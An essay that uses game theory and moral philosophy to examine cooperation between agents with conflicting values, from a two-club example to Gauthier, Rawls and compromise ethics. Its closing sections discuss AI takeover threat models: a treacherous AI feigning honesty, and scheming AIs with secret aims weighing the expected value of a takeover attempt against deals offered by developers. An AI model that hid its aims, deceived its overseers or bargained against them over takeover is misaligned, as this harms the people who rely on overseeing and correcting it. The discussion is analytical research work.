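# Cooperation between agents with conflicting values: communication, commitment and enforcement

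## Where agents with conflicting values can both gain

Agents with conflicting values disagree about what is worth pursuing, and each may regard the other's aims as harmful. They cooperate when they act together or show mutual restraint. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue aims, such as a person, church, state, firm or AI system. Two religious communities can each believe that the other leads people astray and still both prefer peace to a feud. They can cooperate without changing each other's beliefs, but they need an outcome that each prefers to fighting by its own standards, and a way to reach it even though neither has much reason to trust the other.

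The subject draws on political science, economics, moral philosophy and, more recently, research on AI systems that act for different people. These fields share the concepts of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The arguments need only a small part of that theory, and one example can illustrate most of that part.

### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of value

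*Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, a set of propositions in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between two parties' preferences over how to distribute a scarce resource. Two shopkeepers who want the same corner site have such a conflict, but neither minds if the other prospers elsewhere. In a conflict of values, each side counts the other's success as a loss in itself. For example, a record year for the fur trade leaves an animal-rights group worse off by its own standards, even if its budget is unchanged.

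Conflicts over resources and conflicts over values often occur together, and the same work proposes that a fight over resources grows more intense when the parties' positions come from a disagreement about values. Harinck and Druckman (2017), in *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, had 127 pairs of people negotiate over either resources or values. The pairs with a value conflict generally reached lower joint outcomes, but this pattern reversed after an intervention that stressed positive concern for the other negotiator. Better deals were therefore available, and at least part of the shortfall came from how people handle such disputes. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an Integrative Mindset Improves the Subjective Outcomes of Value-Driven Conflicts*, found that value-driven negotiators also saw the negotiation less positively than utility-driven negotiators who got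 the same objective outcome.

### The two-club game

Brian Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) gives a toy example. Two clubs, one for the text editor Emacs and one for its rival Vi, are preparing for a university fair. Each can spend its time on general logistics for the fair (publicity, tables, refreshments) or on its own booth. An hour of logistics brings each club 10 new email signups. An hour on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and the other none.

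If each club has one hour to spend and cares only about its own signups, these are the results, with the Emacs figure first in each cell:

| | Vi helps with logistics | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps with logistics | 20, 20 | 10, 25 |
| Emacs works on its booth | 25, 10 | 15, 15 |

In the table, Emacs does better by working on its own booth whatever Vi does. It gets 25 instead of 20 if Vi helps, and 15 instead of 10 if Vi works on its own booth. The same is true for Vi, so both clubs work on their booths and get 15 each, when they could have had 20 each by helping.

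This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, working on the booth) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) writes the payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

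An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. At the fair, both clubs staying at their booths is an equilibrium, because a club that switched to logistics by itself would drop from 15 to 10. If both clubs helped with logistics, either could raise its payoff from 20 to 25 by returning to its booth, so that is not an equilibrium. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off. Moving from both clubs at their booths (15, 15) to both helping (20, 20) would be a Pareto improvement, but the clubs' only equilibrium is to stay at their booths.

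To test for a Pareto improvement, the Emacs and Vi clubs each compare outcomes by their own standards. Neither club has to compare its payoff with the other's, so parties with no common measure of value can still use the test. This makes it well suited to moral disagreement.

### What hostility does to the payoffs

So far the clubs have had only a conflict of interest. Tomasik's Emacs club thinks that Vi does net harm to the world, so it subtracts half a point for every signup Vi gets, and Vi does the same in reverse. More generally, let each club's utility, the number that sums up everything it cares about, be its own signups minus w times the other's. The first table shows w = 0. With w = 0.5 it becomes:

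| | Vi helps with logistics | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps with logistics | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

This too is a prisoner's dilemma, as Tomasik notes. Both clubs still prefer helping together (10) to ignoring each other (7.5). Emacs's payoff in the table already includes the harm from all 20 of Vi's signups, so if Emacs refused on principle to do anything that helps Vi, it would be counting that harm twice.

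For any w, the payoffs are:

| | Vi helps with logistics | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps with logistics | 20(1 − w), 20(1 − w) | 10 − 25w, 25 − 10w |
| Emacs works on its booth | 25 − 10w, 10 − 25w | 15(1 − w), 15(1 − w) |

Suppose Emacs moves its hour from the booth to logistics. It loses 5 signups and Vi gains 10, each of which counts against Emacs with weight w. Helping therefore leaves Emacs worse off by 5 + 10w, whatever Vi does. When Vi helps, Emacs gains 10 signups and Vi loses 5, so Emacs is better off by 10 + 5w. If both help, each club gains the difference, 5(1 − w).

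Greater hostility thus shrinks the gain from cooperating and increases the advantage of defecting. At w = 0 both are 5. At w = 0.5 the gain is 2.5 and the advantage of defecting is 10, and at w = 0.9 they are 0.5 and 14. This affects every remedy, because a penalty must exceed 5 + 10w to deter defection, and an arrangement is not worth having if running it takes more than 5(1 − w) points from each club.

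At w = 1, the clubs no longer gain from mutual help. Mutual help and mutual neglect both give (0, 0), and the mixed outcomes give 15 to one club and −15 to the other. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. No Pareto improvement exists, and the clubs have nothing to negotiate about. Above w = 1, each club would prefer that both stay at their booths.

Evolutionary game theory uses the same arithmetic to describe spite, which in that literature means a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) gives a payoff matrix from J. Morgan and K. Steiglitz that subtracts β times the other player's payoff, where β is the "degree of spite" and runs from 0 to 1. The Emacs club, however, may have no ill will toward Vi's members and only believe that their editor makes the world worse. The motive doesn't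 affect which deals exist, but it may affect whether w can change, since evidence could weaken a hostility that rests on a belief. Concern for the other side makes w negative and reduces the advantage of defecting, which reaches zero at w = −0.5, where each club values the other's signups half as much as its own. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives a similar threshold for the prisoner's dilemma in general, but with logarithms of the payoffs.

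Unequal hostility is less damaging than the symmetric formula suggests. Suppose Emacs has w = 1.2 and Vi has w = 0. Emacs now rejects mutual help, which gives it a utility of −4, against −3 for mutual neglect. But suppose the clubs plan ten fairs, with both helping at six and Vi helping alone at four. Vi then averages 16 signups, compared with 15 under mutual neglect. Emacs averages 22, for a utility of 2.8, compared with −3. Vi gives up some of its gain from mutual help to make the deal acceptable to Emacs. One party's hostility therefore need not rule out a deal, even when its w exceeds 1.

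Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that real conflicts are rarely zero-sum. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by cooperating against the other. However, a count of possible games is weak evidence about actual disputes, and parties who detest each other are exactly those with a high w. The political scientist Duncan Snidal examined a closely related problem, in which states care more about winning than about doing well. He concluded that such motives impede cooperation between two actors, but matter much less with more than two, or when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

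### Where only trust is missing

The best-known game of that other kind is the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bag a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives typical payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, each hunter wants to cooperate if the other does. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. The risk is that a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects a payoff of 4p from the stag and is sure of 3 from the hare, so he should hunt stag only if p is above three quarters.

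A hunter who is convinced that his partner is coming will come too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the Emacs club still prefers its booth even when it is convinced that Vi will help with logistics. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms remarks that social philosophers have discussed the stag hunt relatively little compared with the prisoner's dilemma. Some critics hold that the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation, since in a true prisoner's dilemma the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium and the "problem" has no solution.

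Much of that dispute disappears once the payoffs can change. In the fair example with w = 0.5, fining a club 11 points for working on its booth while the other helps lowers the payoff from defecting alone from 20 to 9. That is less than the 10 from mutual help, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Hostility has the opposite effect. If each hunter subtracts w times the other's payoff from its own, hunting stag together gives 4(1 − w), while deserting a partner who is waiting for the stag still gives 3, because the partner gets nothing. Once w exceeds one quarter, desertion gives more and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Snidal's reassurance about games that start out friendlier therefore has limits, since moderate ill will is enough to change the game with these payoffs.

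### Three obstacles

Agents can fail to reach an outcome that they would all prefer. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on possible future AI systems with general abilities, Jesse Clifton asks why rational parties end up fighting when every party would prefer some other outcome to the fight. He calls this the inefficiency puzzle, and his answer builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war.

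One obstacle is hidden information. Emacs may not know how much Vi dislikes it, and Vi has reasons to misstate this, because exaggerating its hostility might win better terms and understating it might win trust. In Clifton's example, a country attacks because it thinks its rival will probably give in with little resistance. Attacking can be sensible given what the country knows and still lead to a war that neither side wanted. Sharing information would often prevent such a war, but each side may have military or commercial secrets that it cannot safely reveal.

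Agents can also miss a mutual gain because one cannot believe the other's promise. David Hume described two farmers, one with corn ripe today and the other with corn ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's labour, but whoever gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. Neither farmer has any hidden information, and they fail to cooperate because they understand each other's incentives.

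The last is the temptation to breach, which arises after an agreement is in place. Suppose the clubs agree and Vi starts putting up tables. Emacs still gains 5 + 10w by breaking the agreement and going to its booth. Clifton treats disbelief and temptation as a single problem, the inability to commit, and they are related, since people doubt a promise because they can see the reward for breaking it. But the remedies differ enough to treat the two separately. A party can bind itself beforehand so that others believe it, or others can penalize a breach afterwards.

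Willing parties can also fail to coordinate. Clifton's central case is incompatible commitments, in which each side has bound itself to accept only certain settlements and no settlement is acceptable to both. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* describes a related difficulty with two stages, in which states must first bargain over which of many possible treaties to adopt and then face an enforcement problem like a prisoner's dilemma.

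### Understanding, communication, commitment, institutions

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted the capabilities that overcome such obstacles into four groups, with a small game to show where each is needed. They were proposing a field of AI research, but the scheme also applies to people and states. They took the agents' basic preferences as given and asked how the agents could do better together.

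Understanding comes first because it is enough to fix some failures of cooperation. Suppose two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. The first strictly prefers problem C. The second is happy with either C or D as long as they collaborate, but might pick D after misjudging the first one's preferences. If the second researcher knows those preferences, both will choose C.

Communication can settle which equilibrium to expect in the stag hunt, where knowing the payoffs is not enough. A hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best to hunt stag. Talk is weaker in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One may declare that he will drive straight, but the other may pretend not to hear. Commitment works better than talk here, because a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving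 and crashing.

In the prisoner's dilemma even an unconditional commitment fails, because if one club bound itself to help, the other would do better by not helping. A conditional commitment does work. It binds a party to act in a way that depends on what the other party does. If Emacs can bind itself to help if and only if Vi helps, then at w = 0.5 Vi gets 10 by helping and 7.5 by not helping, so it helps.

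Institutions, the remaining heading, are sets of rules that structure behaviour, from driving conventions to courts. They can steer players towards one of several equilibria, change the payoffs, or link one game to others, as when the clubs know they will meet again next year. Dafoe and colleagues report Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, which means changing the game itself, is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. They also warn that the same skills can be used against the other party or outsiders. The ability to make credible promises is closely related to the ability to make credible threats, and a group may cooperate well in order to shut others out.

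## Reasons to cooperate with an agent whose values one rejects

An Emacs member who thinks Vi makes the world worse may accept that a deal would leave both clubs better off and still ask why she should carry tables for people she opposes. Once Vi has put in its hour, she may also ask why she should put in hers. People have answered by appealing to her own aims, to how rational agents treat their bargains, and to principles for living among people who disagree. These answers differ on what she should do when nobody is watching or when one side is much stronger than the other.

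### Helping because it serves one's own aims

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik proposes, as a rule of thumb, that an agent should help another value system when it can do that system a lot of good while giving up little, and should forgo a small benefit when taking it would seriously harm that system. The rule applies more strongly the more powerful the other side is, and does not apply if the other side is defecting against the agent. He offers several arguments for the rule, which he calls weak.

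Reciprocity is probably the main reason to cooperate with an agent whose values one rejects. A group that one has offended will usually still be around the next year and able to respond. People also feel gratitude and indebtedness even when they can expect no further benefit. This makes them easier to trust, since someone who would feel bad about not returning a favour will probably return it.

The two-club payoffs give a rough idea of how reliable reciprocity has to be. Suppose Emacs helps Vi this year only in the hope that Vi will help next year. Emacs loses 5 + 10w by helping and gains 10 + 5w if Vi helps back, where w is the weight Emacs puts on the harm of a Vi signup. Helping is worthwhile if the chance that Vi returns the favour is above (1 + 2w)/(2 + w), which is one half at w = 0, 80% at w = 0.5 and about 97% at w = 0.9. Reciprocity is therefore a good reason to help a rival, but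 it justifies helping an enemy only if the enemy is unusually dependable. Tomasik's rule covers only help that takes little from the helper, and hostility is one of the things that make helping take more.

How a group treats its opponents also affects whether third parties support it. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, argues that newcomers avoid movements with a reputation for hostility, and that a hostile group loses support it could have had. Most people would back the prevention of intense suffering if it required almost nothing of them, even if they rank it lower than he does. He suggests that people cooperate less than would benefit them because berating those who stray from the cause shows devotion to it, and because humans enjoy opposing an outgroup. But he also lists biases toward cooperating, such as conformity and fear of confrontation, so feeling reluctant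 to compromise is weak evidence against compromising.

According to the argument from norms, each defection weakens a general habit of cooperation that benefits everyone. Tomasik cites the Nonproliferation Treaty, which scores of formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as renouncing nuclear weapons became the mark of a good international citizen. This is decent evidence that norms influence states, but weaker evidence that one club should make sacrifices to maintain a norm, because the club bears the whole burden and almost all of the benefit goes to others. Tomasik concedes that any one person's contribution to global cooperation is minuscule, but argues that it matters because the stakes are so large.

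Moral uncertainty is a different kind of reason to cooperate, because it changes the payoffs. The Emacs member could have grown up a Vi user, might become one, and should perhaps treat other people's convictions as some evidence of what she would believe after more thought. Suppose she values a Vi signup at −0.5 but gives a one-in-five chance to Vi's being right, in which case the signup would be worth +1. Its expected value is then −0.2. For her, the advantage of defecting drops from 10 to 7, and the gain from mutual help rises from 2.5 to 4. This argument applies only to someone who has doubts about her values. The calculation also assumes that she can compare the stakes of two moral views on one scale, which philosophers dispute, and that her own signups would keep their value if Vi were right.

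The essay also contains a section by Caspar Oesterheld on "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that if the other player reasons as you do, your choice to cooperate makes it likely that they will cooperate too. Oesterheld doubts that this gives humans much reason to cooperate with each other, because they mostly don't think alike enough. He finds the idea more useful for dealing with distant agents, elsewhere in the universe or beyond it, whom one will never meet.

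Tomasik says that if bargains were perfectly reliable and the parties could transfer value freely, each should provide any help whose benefit B to the other exceeds its cost C to itself, take C back as payment, and split the remaining B − C. In practice, partners forget or cheat, and it can be hard to tell whether a concession is real or something the other side was going to do anyway. For small matters, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the gain is worth. As an example of niceness that failed, Tomasik cites Barack Obama's series of concessions to congressional Republicans, for which he thinks Obama got nothing.

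Most of these reasons apply only if others can see what one does, so they don't rule out cheating in secret. Tomasik argues against secret cheating because a single slip could ruin a reputation and deceivers show signs of deception without noticing. He thinks it is best to be someone who really wants to help. He admits to "a little bit of faith" in this view, but points out that almost everyone recognises something like the Golden Rule, and asks why it would be so widespread if it were a bad policy.

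The argument about risk is sound, but its force depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose Emacs gains 5 signups by skipping its hour, and exposure would end the mutual help, which is worth 5 signups to Emacs at each of the next ten fairs. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below one in ten, as it surely is on some occasions. The argument from popularity is weaker. Each of us gains when other people follow the Golden Rule, so parents and preachers have a reason to teach it whether or not following it benefits the pupil.

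### The Foole and the constrained maximiser

Thomas Hobbes gave the same doubt to a character in *Leviathan* (1651), the Foole, who holds that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole knows that people make covenants and call it injustice to break them, but he asks whether injustice may sometimes be reasonable, if it benefits the man who commits it and leaves him strong enough to ignore what others say or do about it. His question is hardest to answer when the other party has already done its part. Once Vi has put up the tables, for example, Emacs cannot lose that help by breaking the agreement.

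Hobbes replied to the Foole that a man who openly reasons like this can't expect anyone to accept him as an ally, and survives only through other people's mistakes. But Hobbes did not trust this argument to make men keep their word, and wanted a sovereign who could force them to. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this a political answer to the Foole. The philosopher David Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people who care only about their own aims conclude that they should keep their bargains, even when no one forces them to.

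In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves him best at the moment of choice. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement even when breaking it would serve her better, provided she expects the others to keep it too. She defects against anyone she believes to be a cheat, but with a partner she trusts she cooperates even in the last round of a game whose end both players know, when no later round can reward her for it.

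Her restraint can benefit her only if other people can tell what she is like. Cheats would find no partners if everyone's disposition were visible, but they would do best if nobody's were. Gauthier assumed a middle case he called translucency, in which people can judge one another's dispositions better than by guesswork but make mistakes.

The argument then rests on a calculation. People meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. A share r are constrained maximisers, and the rest are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability q that she is fooled into cooperating while he defects. In every other case both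 defect and get P.

A constrained maximiser starts from P. She gains R − P when she meets her own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses P − S when a cheat fools her, with probability (1 − r)q. So she expects

P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S).

A straightforward maximiser also starts from P, and gains T − P when he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her. He expects

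P + rq(T − P).

Restraint pays if the first amount is larger than the second. Cancelling P and dividing through by rq(R − P) gives

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P)).

The left side measures how often honest people recognise one another relative to how often cheats fool them. The first term on the right is the reward for successful cheating divided by the gain from cooperation. It is always above 1 in a prisoner's dilemma, so honest people should give up honesty if they recognise one another no more often than cheats fool them. The second term is the loss from being cheated, which grows as cheats become more common.

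In the two-club game with r = ½, the threshold works out at 3(1 + w)/(1 − w), or 3 for clubs that are indifferent to each other and 9 at w = 0.5. For other populations it is:

| | One in ten is constrained | Half are | Nine in ten are |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 11 | 3 | 2.1 |
| w = 0.5 | 41 | 9 | 5.4 |
| w = 0.9 | 281 | 57 | 32 |

At w = 0.5 in an evenly divided population, a constrained maximiser must recognise cheats at least eight times in nine, even if she always recognises her own kind. Friends who deal with each other often might manage that, but political enemies probably wouldn't, because they know each other mainly by rumour and have strong reasons to misrepresent themselves. Gauthier's reply to the Foole is weakest for the people this report is about, because hostility raises the accuracy they need and also tends to make them less accurate.

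The calculation treats r as fixed, whatever the players choose. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this fits only a single reasoner joining a population that follows fixed rules. When two rational players both choose their dispositions, he finds that they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The formulas show part of the problem. If nobody else is constrained, r is 0, and the lone constrained maximiser gets less than P, because cheats sometimes fool her and she never meets another constrained maximiser, so straightforward maximising is the better choice. If everyone else is constrained, r is 1, and constraint is the better choice if p/q is above (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 at w = 0 and 5 at w = 0.5.

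So when recognition is good enough, choosing a disposition is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Each person does well to be trustworthy if the others are, and badly if they aren't, and reason alone doesn't determine which will happen. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier no longer defended the details of his book after 1993, and came to think that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation must solve an assurance game.

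Even if the calculations are correct, they show only that it is beneficial to *be* a constrained maximiser, whereas the Foole asked about an act. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, lays out the step on which the argument depends: it is rational to acquire the disposition, and once one has it, it is rational to act on it towards others who have it too. The second claim doesn't obviously follow from the first. A shopkeeper may be safer if thieves know that he would chase them into traffic over a stolen apple, and it could be rational for him to become such a man. But if a thief steals an apple anyway, it is still foolish for the shopkeeper to run into traffic.

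A defender can say that the cases differ, since the constrained maximiser's partner has already rewarded her for being the sort of person who pays. That explains why she is glad to have the disposition, but she still gains nothing by paying now, which was the Foole's point. Uzan-Milofsky concludes that rational calculation alone can't get people to take moral rules to heart, and that Gauthier had built impartiality into his idea of a fully rational person from the start. This seems right as philosophy, but Gauthier's argument still has some value as practical advice, because few people can be selectively honest without others noticing.

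### Reasons owed to the other side

If an Emacs member keeps her bargain because cheating is risky, or because honest people get better partners, she is still acting for the sake of Emacs. Many philosophers think she also owes something to the Vi members themselves.

Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, describes a case in which Adele thinks policy X is best and Betty thinks Z is. They have exhausted their arguments, and Betty accepts the procedure that gave Adele her way. Kappel asks whether Adele, who is under no pressure to compromise, has any reason to settle for Y, a policy between the two. The philosopher Simon May argues that she doesn't. Peace, expediency and future favours can all justify a compromise, but on his view disagreement itself never gives a principled reason to depart from the policy one thinks best.

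Kappel agrees with May that Adele can't coherently think both that X is best, all things considered, and that she has most reason to choose Y. But he argues that the disagreement between Adele and Betty can itself affect which policy is best. X may be the policy Adele would want if everyone agreed with her. Since they don't, respect for Betty, reciprocity or the wish to include her may make Y the better policy. How much weight these considerations deserve is a separate question, and an Emacs member who gives them none is not making a logical mistake.

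In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asks what a lasting settlement between people with conflicting values could rest on. He describes a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps because it currently serves that party's aims. His model is a treaty between two states that neither gains by breaking. Either state would break it if the balance of power shifted in its favor. He thought that toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was a modus vivendi. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each tolerated the other only while it couldn't win.

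Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which each party accepts the terms as right for reasons in its own doctrine. A Catholic may believe that God wants people to come to faith freely, and a sceptic may believe that nobody knows enough to impose a creed. Both accept toleration but share few of the reasons for it. The test is whether a party would still keep the terms if it became dominant. Gauthier's bargainers would fail this test, and so would anyone whose only reasons were the ones Tomasik gives from reciprocity and reputation.

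T. M. Scanlon's account of morality gives one possible reason to cooperate. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so we owe other people conduct that we could justify to them. An overlapping consensus needs doctrines that are compatible with such a reason, and not all are. Rawls hoped that a modus vivendi might grow into something better as people came to value the arrangement they had first accepted out of weakness. Religious toleration in Europe seems to have developed this way, though it took a very long time.

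### How far toleration stretches

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the liberal idea beyond religious differences to agents with much stranger values. His contrasting example is Clippy, an imaginary AI made famous by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which wants only to turn the universe into paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power might do the same to create as much pleasure as possible. He thinks humans can do better by being nice, which in his sense means giving some weight to what other agents want simply because they want it. A nice agent doesn't kill or enslave others, and it helps them on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice.

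Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their money on filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal has no complaint against them, or against neighbours who listen to noise music, collect stamps or go to a Mormon church, as long as none of them break laws or hurt anyone. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do with what is properly theirs a "meddling preference". He argues that if people may use force against every difference in values, the result will be either constant violence or everyone having the same values, and probably violence used to make everyone's values the same.

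Suppose the paperclip-lovers are also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and grow so rich by honest trade that most of the future's resources will go to paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs from murder and theft and doesn't justify the same response. It is closer, in his view, to losing a race to settle empty land than to being invaded. He also thinks that if people come to share the world with AIs that matter morally, wanting different things isn't enough reason to deny those AIs all influence, since the same reasoning would exclude many humans.

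Exceptions to boundaries pose a problem for this view. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, and Carlsmith says the same of conscious digital minds on a home computer. Applying this rule requires already knowing who can be a victim. Opponents of the fur trade see a fur farm as a place where people torture victims, while the farmer sees a private business. Liberal norms help much less with disputes over who counts, which are often the most bitter conflicts of value, than with disputes over how people use what belongs to them. Carlsmith concedes that these norms are not neutral and that drawing the lines is hard. He also concedes that a world could respect property and law and still end up without love, joy or even consciousness. Agents who care about these things need enough power to preserve them.

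### Complicity and rotten compromises

Even for a person who finds some partners unacceptable, compromising with Vi need not betray her convictions, because a compromise concerns what people do. Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, gives the example of two doctors who disagree about which drug to use and agree to try one for three days and then the other for at least six. Each still thinks the other is mistaken, and neither has lied. Räikkä argues against the common view that disputes over principle are inherently harder to settle than disputes over interests. He thinks the difference is that someone who argues from principle must think her opponent *ought* to agree, whereas a person selling a flat can ask for a price without claiming that it is the right one.

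His example of the two doctors also shows how compromise can go wrong. Sometimes the treatments in between are riskier than either doctor's first choice, though better than leaving the patient untreated. One doctor should then give way, perhaps on the understanding that the other will next time. Likewise, a moral compromise that satisfies nobody's principles may be worse than taking turns.

The more serious worry about cooperating with such an agent is what the deal helps bring about. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), Avishai Margalit defends many unjust compromises for the sake of peace, but calls a compromise rotten if it sets up or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of systematic cruelty and humiliation. He thinks rotten compromises are wrong whatever their benefits. One of his examples is the accommodation of slavery in the United States Constitution.

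Margalit's prohibition is a different kind of objection from a high w. In the last section, an Emacs club with w = 1.2 refused an even exchange of help but accepted a deal in which Vi did extra work. An agent with any finite w will accept a deal if the terms favour it enough. The prohibition holds however favourable the terms are, and it applies to the content of the agreement more than to the character of the partner. One may sign a fishing treaty with a slave-owning state, unless the treaty is what keeps slavery going.

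A critic can reply that refusing a rotten compromise also harms people. If the alternative is a war that kills more people and frees nobody, others suffer so that the negotiator can avoid complicity. Margalit responds by keeping the class of rotten compromises small, so that the absolute rule against them rarely applies. This makes the rule easier to accept, but it then gives no guidance on most of the agreements people worry about. For those, a negotiator has to ask what the other side will do with its gains and whether it would have done the same without her cooperation.

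### When one side does not need the other

A bargain requires each side to have something the other wants. Suppose the Vi club shrinks to two members, and its hour of logistics now brings Emacs 2 signups instead of 10. Emacs still loses 5 by helping at w = 0, so an exchange of help leaves it 3 worse off. In Gauthier's formula R − P is now negative, so restraint cannot benefit Emacs, however well it recognises honest partners. If Emacs could also seize Vi's table unopposed and gain 8 signups, Vi would have to offer more than 8 to be left alone.

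Räikkä notes that compromises between unequal parties are common and often unfair, but that each party still gets something it values. The weak party in this example can't get even an unfair compromise. Neither can animals, people not yet born, or anyone too ill or poor to be useful. A theory that derives all moral duties from mutual advantage gives them no protection, and many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to it.

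The usual reply is that mutual advantage is only part of morality, and that compassion, or duties that hold regardless of power, protect those who can't bargain. This is a good answer for people who already have compassion, but it gives up on finding a reason that binds every rational agent whatever it cares about. Another reply is that the strong may one day be weak, and might want a rule of mercy in place by then. That helps between parties whose positions could reverse, but it does nothing to restrain someone who expects to remain stronger and can use their current strength to make sure of it.

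If Clippy is the stronger party, being rational does not by itself give it a reason to leave humanity a few stars. Some people hope a sufficiently rational AI would do so, because certain theories of rational choice recommend cooperation in one-off prisoner's dilemmas where the textbook theory recommends defection. But an agent that follows those theories cooperates when the other party's action depends on its own, so that cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If people have already built and released the AI, or would release it whatever it was going to do, sharing the universe with them earns it no paperclips. To strike a real bargain, they would have to release it only if it would in fact share, and they would have to be able to tell whether it would. A treacherous AI has every reason to look honest, and it may be far better at deceiving people than they are at judging it. This is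 the risk of exploitation that Gauthier calls q. People who could understand an AI's mind well enough to rely on its promise could perhaps have built one that would share without a promise.

Carlsmith sets aside whether AIs will be nice and asks how humans should behave, and his ethical case doesn't depend on getting anything in return. He agrees with the pessimists that the practical benefits of tolerance come mostly from agents of broadly comparable power finding it better to live together than to fight. But they picture a jump from human control to a world in which one side holds all the power, while he thinks there may be crucial stages in between when humans and AIs with other values are close enough in strength, at least in expectation, for a fair arrangement to serve both. Whether a deal with AI is worth attempting depends heavily on whether such a period occurs and how long it lasts.

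### Giving both sides something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best to disable the other first. They propose changing these incentives by giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, much as corporations can now. The two sides could then trade in many small transactions, and each would lose the future gains if it attacked. They argue that a right not to be harmed would do much less to prevent conflict, because it gives an AI no stake in continued dealings. Their case for these rights rests on human safety, so it would hold even if AIs had no welfare to protect.

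Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), consider AI systems that secretly have aims of their own but are still too weak to take over. A developer might offer such a system some future resources in return for revealing its aims or working honestly on safety. The AI might accept if the offer is worth more to it than attempting a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to the AI, a failed one would be worth nothing, and the chance of success is 5%. The attempt then has an expected value of 5, so the AI does better by accepting any offer it values at more than 5, if it is sure the developer will keep its promise. If it thinks the chance of that is only one in four, the offer has to be worth more than 20.

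An AI has reason to doubt a developer's promises, because the developer controls what it sees and can retrain or delete it, and the AI cannot sue. The developer, in turn, may be unable to tell the AI's honest work from a good imitation. A stronger AI would also demand more in a deal. If it valued a successful fight at 100 and a failed one at 0, and had a 60% chance of success, it would want a deal worth more than 60 even from a developer it trusted completely. Property and contract rights likewise restrain an AI only while it gains more from trade than it could take by force. Developers who want to rely on deals or legal rights therefore have a reason to make their promises believable early, while the AI still has more to gain from a deal than from a fight.

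## Agreeing on terms and dividing the gains

Two parties who both want a deal must still find one that each prefers to no deal, and if there are several, they must choose among them. The exchange was easy for the clubs at the fair because each offered an hour of the same work. People in a moral conflict usually want quite different things from each other, and may also disagree about what split would be fair.

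### Trading on moral differences

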